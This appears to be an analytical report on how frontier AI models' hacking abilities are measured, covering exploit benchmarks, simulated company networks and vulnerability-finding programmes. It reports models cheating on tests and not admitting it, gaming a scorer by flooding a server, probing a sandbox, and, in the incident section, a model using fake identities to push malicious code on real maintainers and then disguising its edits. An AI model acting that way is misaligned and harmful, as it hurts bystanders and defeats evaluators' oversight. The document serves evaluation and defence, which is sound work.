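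### Isolated functions and false alarms

Fort's test responded to Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview, whose main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The flaw was the same kind of mistake as the unchecked name, in code that handles data from the network. Fort gave the function to eight small or cheap models, told them that the length came from a network packet, and asked for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One model recovered the full chain of reasoning, while another described the code as robust.

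Fort concluded that a company's advantage in AI security comes from the system around the model. AISLE's business is such a system. He acknowledged that his tests were an upper bound on what these models would do in a fully autonomous scan, because he had isolated the code and sometimes added hints. The models also had no tools, so he could not test whether their ideas for exploits worked.

Chase Brower made the most damaging reply, writing on X that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after he gave it the patched function. Fort then had six models review each version three times. They found the flaw in all 18 reviews of the original code but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 reviews of the patched code, and only one model was right every time. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models in an earlier AISLE test misread a short, safe piece of Java as vulnerable, which suggests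 that larger models share the problem.

False alarms matter because most code is sound. If 10 of 10,000 functions are flawed, a model that catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound functions would report 9 real flaws and about 200 false alarms. Only about one in 23 reports would be correct. If an expert needed five hours to check each report, finding the nine real flaws would take over 1,000 hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of the reports would be correct.

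Running the same model on only the 10 flawed functions would produce nine successes and no false alarms, because there would be no sound code to flag. Fort's first result has this weakness, and so does Amazon's test of Fable 5, judging by its published descriptions. The two-thirds false-alarm rate on patched code probably overstates the problem, because a function that recently had a flaw looks more suspicious than ordinary code. But even a far lower rate would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms in a scan of a whole operating system.

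Fort argues that a good system handles false alarms by checking the model's reports. If a report claims that an input crashes the program, the system can automatically run that input to see. This takes more computing but removes most false alarms about visible crashes. It helps much less with flaws that leave the program running normally, such as showing one customer another's records.

### Triggering a described flaw

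CyberGym applies this kind of check to everything a model submits. Its flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs and records what breaks them. The typical codebase has about 390,000 lines, and the typical description of the flaw has 24 words. The scoring program runs the model's input on the software versions from just before and just after the patch. The model succeeds only if the first version crashes and the second doesn't, which indicates that the input triggered the described flaw and not another one.

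When Wang, Shi and colleagues introduced CyberGym in 2025, GPT-5 had the best result, 22.0%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that by June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version OpenAI built for security work, had scored 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 81.8%. Leading models can therefore usually turn a brief description of a vulnerability into a working demonstration. This matters for real attacks because public vulnerability reports often contain a description but no working example. CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and does not test what a model could do after the crash.

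### From a crash to control

ExploitBench measures that next stage. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target because it has several layers of defence, including an internal sandbox that isolates the memory holding a page's data. The benchmark leaves the standard defences on.

Its 16 steps form five tiers, and the scoring program checks each step mechanically. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the program hides a random number there and requires the exploit to return that number. It repeats the check three times with the memory rearranged, so an exploit that relies on a memorised address fails. Lee and Brumley credited a model with a step if it succeeded in any of three runs. For four of the nine models, the figures below show the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model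 reached each tier.

| Tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Reach memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results show why it matters whether the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report merely triggered a flaw or took control. In May 2026 all nine models could trigger some flaws in V8, but only Mythos Preview regularly got past the sandbox. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare reaching the top tier to taking over one browser tab.

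Other models have since caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that the most capable models reached the top tier on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. OpenAI later reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores below 100% can include credit for lower tiers, so they don't show how often a model reached the top tier. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% in the government test without reaching the top tier on any flaw.

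ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. To read the flag, the model has to run code with privileges it should not have. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. Existing defences thus stopped most of the exploits, which the headline figures do not show. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was reporting scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

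Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. The models solved 239 tasks between them, with some models given six hours per task.

### Flaws that nobody has described

Researchers can test discovery by giving a model code that contains an old flaw and withholding the flaw's description. GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of CyberGym tasks when it received only the code, and in about 9% when it also received the description. This shows that a 24-word hint can more than double a model's success rate, but it is weak evidence about current models because the experiment used one from 2025.

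Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests whether a model can both find a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency, and exploit it to steal the money in a simulation. For the version in Cheng and colleagues' report, Anthropic chose 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the training data of every tested model ended, so the data could not have included them. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The dollar total exaggerates small differences in skill, because failing on one contract that holds a lot of money can lower a model's total by millions. Every contract in the set also had a flaw worth exploiting, and an attacker picking contracts at random could not count on that.

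Searching current software avoids that last problem, but it cannot yield a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the software still contains. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with no hints. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22, including 4 that GPT-4.1 also found.

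### Scores that are too high

A model with internet access can sometimes look up the answer to a challenge. CAISI found cases of this in its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past CTF competitions, many of which have solutions online. GPT-5 solved challenges this way in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one. CAISI also found that the models could open a configuration file that contained one of the flags. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but on a set of 40 tasks a few cases can change a model's ranking.

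In other cases, a model passes a test without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, which requires exploits for known flaws in web software, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring program counted the outage as a success even though GPT-4o had not written the exploit.

Taking an unintended route can also be a sign of greater skill. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used it for 120. In the other successful runs, the models had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally they rejected the assigned flaw as unusable and searched for a new one. Wang, Schiller and colleagues exclude these runs from their main score to compare models on the same flaws. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the higher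 count is arguably the better measure of danger, except where the model relied on prior knowledge of a public flaw in the old software.

Testers now have to check for such behaviour routinely. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some cyber tests, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the exercise. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. It also found that asking the models could not replace this review, because they did not reliably admit what they had done.

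A model can score higher on a benchmark if it remembers the flaws from its training data. The known CVEs in Amazon's test raise the same concern. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested for this in CyberGym by comparing each model's success rates on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference for any of four models. But the later groups were small, and GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. The result makes a large effect unlikely for most of the models but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

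GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39.0% on a set of flaws from June to August 2026, according to figures reproduced by noze. Recall of published flaws and exploits could explain much of the gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, or V8's defences may have improved. The two scores alone cannot separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, the 39.0% score is a better guide to how the model would do against a newly patched browser.

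### Scores that are too low

Other errors make a model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous when an official is deciding whether to release it. The simplest is stopping the test too early. Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave two Claude models six hours per ExploitGym task instead of two. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The shorter limit therefore understated the stronger model's ability more and made the gap between the two look smaller. UK AISI has also found that raising the compute limit changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress.

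A model's score also depends on the harness and instructions, and the best set-up differs between models. Lee and Brumley added reminders during the run, for example to keep going or submit partial work. With these, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. In OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 reached the top tier on one flaw, which it had never done in the standard harness.

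Comparisons can be uneven as a result. Cheng and colleagues state that all models in ExploitGym ran with identical prompts, but Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. The extra file may have made little difference, but it is a reason to be cautious about small gaps in scores. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of ExploitGym in the original paper but about 26% according to Neowin, so the effect of the set-up might be large.

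Some models score lower because they stop too early. Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15, because Opus 4.7 often decided early on that a flaw was not exploitable. OpenAI's o4-mini scored poorly on CyberGym partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. The test had no user to answer, but a person using the model could have told it to continue.

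A refusal can also look like inability. Most of the tests above ran with safeguards off, but a model can still refuse because of its training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 declined 23, and each refusal counted as a failure. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues restored OpenAI's standard filters, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first command in 88.2% of runs, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. It had written 120 working exploits with the filters off.

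### Tests that have become too easy

CyberGym's best score rose from 22% to over 85% in about a year. When several models score near the top of a test, the test is saturated and no longer shows which model is stronger or by how much. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that by late 2025 his company considered the public benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells a competing form of testing, but the scores support his complaint.

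Benchmark saturation has confused the debate over how exceptional the Mythos models are. GPT-5.5 is only two percentage points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but on ExploitBench, under the same conditions, the older Mythos Preview took control of V8 through 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 through none. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's equal performance on a range of cyber benchmarks as a sign that Anthropic was exaggerating.

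Security professionals had written that Mythos-class models were not "uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They were therefore right about triggering a described flaw but wrong, as of that spring, about exploiting a well-defended browser engine. Exploitation also involves more than one skill, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel in ExploitGym, by 22 successes to 12.

Adding new flaws can keep a benchmark difficult for a while, as it did for ExploitBench in summer 2026, and it also reduces the problem of memorised answers. But scores from different months are then no longer comparable unless testers rerun the older models. Slater wants future tests to record how much effort and money an attack takes, which would still separate two models that both succeed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model,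 so Anthropic relied on having it search real software for unknown flaws and build exploits for them.

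## Simulated company networks

An exploit for one program rarely gets an attacker everything they want. To steal a company's research files, an attacker might break into one machine, look for others, steal an employee's login, and use it to move between machines until they reach the files. CTFs mostly test these skills one at a time. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved from adapting public CTFs to building its own networks because the CTFs were too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network.

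A simulated company network is a cyber range, a simulation in which a model can attempt a whole attack, in principle without touching anyone's real machines. The tester gives the model a goal and a machine to start from, and the model has to work out the steps itself. Later steps depend on earlier ones, unlike the puzzles in a set of CTFs, so a model that never steals the first login never gets to try the second machine.

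### Why success at single steps predicts little

Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must be completed in order, and a model has an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each one. Its chance of finishing the attack is 0.95^32, or about 19%. That chance depends heavily on the success rate at each step and on whether the model can try again after a failure.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps with one try at each | Chance of finishing with two tries at each |
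|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A model that solves 90% of separate puzzles and one that solves 99% would both look very good, but with one try per step, the first would almost never complete the attack and the second usually would. A model that detects its mistakes and can retry does far better, so persistence matters a lot on ranges.

The last column is optimistic because a second try is often less likely to work than the first, as with repeated attempts at a benchmark task, and a defender who notices the first try may prevent the second. One step that the model can't do will stop every run, however good the model is at the other 31.

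### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal logins, move between machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It allows each run up to 100 million tokens, twice its limit for a hard CTF.

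In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps each, more than half of the range.

UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed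 "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts each are too few to rank models that succeed 3 and 6 times. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead about 13% of the time by chance. Even a real difference may be small at each step. With equally difficult steps and no retries, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double completions from 30% to 60%. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of an improvement, because no model had completed it before. This success also means that a test of an early version may understate the abilities of the model a developer eventually releases under the same name.

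Failures are harder to interpret. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office-network part of "Cooling Tower", so its failure showed nothing about its skill with industrial equipment. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that such a stall could mean the model lacked the security skill for that step or could not keep a long plan going. A person guiding the model could help with the second problem much more easily than with the first.

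The token budget also limits the results. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and attackers could afford more, since a full run with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85.

UK AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

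### "Zero Energy"

UK AISI planted weaknesses in both of these ranges so that a route to the goal existed. It then spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", a simulated company doing sensitive commercial research, with no planted route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each had their own system of accounts. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, and automated software on the machines looked for attacks.

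The models started on a machine connected to this network but had no login for it. UK AISI told them only their goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of the password to the research section's main administrator account. Recovering it would give them control of the section's Windows machines.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though UK AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it.

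GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months people spent building the range, which is a different task from breaking into it. Nobody appears to have published a time for human attackers on "Zero Energy".

The models' methods impressed UK AISI as much as their score did. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The result is strong evidence that the models can work out an attack nobody has laid out for them, because a memorised list of standard techniques would not have been enough. UK AISI also concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical"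 rating of the models' cyber abilities.

The test conditions affect how far the result extends to real companies.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Shows what the models can do, not what a public user could get from them |
| No security team watching or responding | Made the attack easier |
| A router error that let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Made the attack easier |
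| Some Windows protections switched off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Probably made the attack easier |
| No internet access | Probably made the attack harder |
| Simple tools, a limited budget and no human guidance | Made the attack harder |
| A small network with no cloud services, real staff or old equipment | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |

The router error narrows the claim most, because it let the models skip breaking into the outward-facing machines, which UK AISI had meant to be the first step. The models still had no login, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The runs therefore show that the models could get from a foothold to control of the research section, but not whether they could have got in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

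One of the disabled Windows protections, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets away from intruders. UK AISI turned it off because it worked badly inside the simulation. The models' task was to recover a login secret, so turning it off may have helped them, and the result may not apply unchanged to a company that runs Credential Guard.

UK AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities. That is right for a network like this one, because a larger budget or a skilled human partner could only improve the best achievable result. The models could do worse against real companies, which may have defenders. UK AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

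### What an undefended network leaves out

A security team could change the outcome of an attack. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a 2026 exercise in which human testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, got into two organisations. The water facility quickly noticed the intruders, isolated them and stopped them going further, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A range with no defenders resembles the government organisation, so the results are relevant to organisations like it, but nobody knows how many of the successful runs a team like the water facility's would have stopped.

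The ranges also don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a model has no reason to avoid them and will probably set off many. Even a record of those alarms would not show how stealthy the model could be if someone told it to avoid detection. UK AISI says it is adding active defences for this reason.

Other testers have found that models are weaker at evading detection, which UK AISI's ranges don't test. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol sets of short tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model averaged 100% on network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%, but its score on evading detection barely rose, from 51% to 52%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study using an open set of ranges, likewise found that models left warning signs when they faced defences. They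 also struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and their results varied widely between runs. The "Zero Energy" results suggest that the best models have since overcome much of the trouble with long chains, but they provide no evidence of similar progress in stealth.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This does not necessarily contradict "Zero Energy", because the targets were different and UK AISI's network was hardened only in some respects. The safest reading is that GPT-6 Astra can defeat many good static defences when nobody interferes.

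### When the models attacked real people

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the models could download tools. In 10 of the runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes a passage of the technical report that gives the same totals for actions and runs.

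Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no harm from the actions, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

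The counts imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, about one in five, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. One Mythos 5 agent had left public messages and account details that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. UK AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, which led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. These errors cannot fully explain the behavior, since in other runs the model had everything it needed and still broke the rules.

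UK AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. The project was hosted on GitHub, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's written reasoning as judging it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". But the model also seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Testers have to switch the classifiers off to measure capability, and the July test shows that this can put bystanders at risk even when every tester has good intentions. There were other causes too. The models could reach real people only because the internet connection was open. Nobody had told the models not to deceive anyone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The activity began on July 25. UK AISI's general security monitoring caught it on July 28, and staff then contained it within about an hour. CyberScoop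 noted that other testers had made similar mistakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents of their own before this one.

UK AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun adding live monitoring. In September it published a test of the same behaviour inside a simulation. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in 29.2% of runs, without touching a real system (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). For "Zero Energy", UK AISI kept the internet off throughout, which protected outsiders but also denied the models a resource that any real attacker would have.

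## Evidence from real software and real attackers

Benchmarks and cyber ranges are artificial. During 2026, developers and their partners also ran models on browsers, operating systems and other software in daily use, where nobody knew which flaws remained. A flaw found this way is good evidence of a model's skill, especially once the software's maker accepts the report and writes a fix. Totals of such flaws are harder to interpret, because they depend on how much people spent searching and how they counted.

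### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, instead of releasing it to everyone, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, these partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

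Anthropic also used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects, where it reported 23,019 possible flaws. The table shows what happened to the ones that the model rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number by May 22, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reports that experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked reports that described a real flaw | 1,587 |
| Checked reports that deserved the high or critical rating | 1,094 |
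| Flaws that Anthropic had passed on to maintainers | 530 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and about 91% of the reports they checked described real flaws. One confirmed flaw was in an encryption library that billions of devices use, and it would have let an attacker run a fake banking site that looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the full set contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is accurate only if the 4,450 unchecked reports resemble the checked ones.

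The number of patches is small. Anthropic pointed out that many maintainers were still within the 90 days the industry normally allows for a fix, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but Schneier is right that outsiders could not check the partners' figure of 10,000.

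By September, outsiders could check a little more. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger. The total had risen to 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, 2,096 as reported but not yet fixed, and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, and Garrity could not explain the difference.

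Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weak because those entries make up 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure were right, and withdrawing a report takes much less time than writing a patch. Some of the open reports may still turn out to be wrong, though.

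Slow fixing is dangerous, and attackers can also work backwards from a finished patch to the flaw it fixes before users install it. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, the model built 8 working exploits on its own. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws of this kind took a month or more to exploit. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

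Anthropic has since merged Glasswing into its three-level access programme for security professionals. In October, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still described fixing bugs as the bottleneck.

### Mozilla's fixes to Firefox

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, was one of the organisations that tested Mythos Preview. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

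Mozilla's own engineers wrote and shipped these fixes, so there is little doubt the bugs were real. It is less clear how many of them an attacker could have used. Mozilla rates a bug high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and it causes certain kinds of memory error, and it generally doesn't test whether the bug can be exploited by building an exploit. A single high-rated bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the attacker would still be inside the sandbox. Mozilla's logs also recorded the model trying many times to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

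People did much of the work. Mozilla's engineers had spent months building a system that pointed models at particular files, made them prove each suspected bug with a working test case, and removed duplicates. Years earlier, Mozilla had tried older models without such a system and given up on wider use because they raised too many false alarms. More than 100 people then contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla credits the results to both better models and better techniques for using them.

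### Anthropic's five attack chains

Most of the Firefox bugs were single flaws, not complete attacks. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model developed in the lab. *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists the impact and fix for each.

| Target | What the attack could do | What the attacker needed | Fix |
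|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Run code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | One visit to a malicious web page | October 20, 2026 |
| Safari | Read the user's data on other sites, such as email or a bank account | One visit to a malicious web page | June 29, 2026 |
| Android | Copy photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
| Windows | Crash a server and keep it down | A server with a particular web protocol switched on | April 2026 |
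| Linux | Run any command on a server, with no login | A server using a particular network feature | October 15, 2026 |

The Chrome attack combined four flaws and went well beyond the top tier of ExploitBench, which ends inside one browser tab. Anthropic says only a few specialist teams could do such work before.

Outsiders can confirm only part of the account. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes, but Google's notes do not credit them for all 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic says it reported, and the public record of the Windows flaw lists no finder. Outsiders also cannot confirm how much the model did alone. Anthropic described the human part as "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" but, as The Hacker News points out, did not specify what people did at each step.

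Five successes also give no success rate, because they don't show how many targets the model failed on or how much each attempt cost.

### OpenAI's figures for Firefox and Linux

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, to selected customers on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's main results and notes that they all come from the company's own tests. In Firefox, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought.

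GPT-6 Cyber's 81 bugs are less than half of the 180 high-rated bugs from Mythos Preview, but the counts don't show which model is weaker. By the time of GPT-6 Cyber's search, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs, presumably including most of the easy ones, and had written new code that might contain new flaws. The result shows that the spring search missed serious flaws or that newer code introduced some.

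OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that looks for flaws in the Linux kernel, checks them, builds exploits and drafts patches. In one run it did this for 948 flaws, which cost $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts that at roughly $1,280 per flaw. All 948 let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, so an attacker without an account would first need another way in.

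A working exploit is much stronger proof than a crash because it rules out most false alarms and shows that the flaw matters. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, overstates the result by treating drafted patches as finished. The kernel's maintainers have to review and accept each patch before it protects anyone. Fadilpašić also reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which leaves roughly 630 that were not. The discussed flaws are less impressive as discoveries, but they may be more urgent to fix, since attackers could read the same discussions.

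According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and exploited 948, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. This comparison is more informative than one between two companies' totals, because both models worked on the same software with the same harness. If OpenAI also gave them the same budget, the newer model was nearly six times as productive.

### Better models or bigger searches

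Budgets are the main difficulty in judging how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions.

Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI adds that some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and that Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version.

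The evidence on discovery looked dramatic but was harder to interpret, because organisations got a new model and began searching much more at the same time. The number of serious CVEs from 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 in June, over 3.5 times the highest month before the model's announcement. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for the search for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had started a similar programme called Daybreak.

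An invented example shows why this matters.

| Search | Spending | Flaws found | Flaws per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, March | $10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| New model, April | $100,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Older model with April's budget | $100,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

The company finds ten times as many flaws in April, but it also spends ten times as much. Whether the new model improved the search depends on the last row. If the older model would also have found 200 flaws with $100,000, the new model added nothing. But searches usually yield less as they go on, because the easy flaws turn up first. If the older model would have found only 60, the new one more than tripled the result, even though flaws per dollar stayed the same. To find out, the company would have to give both models the same budget on the same unpatched code.

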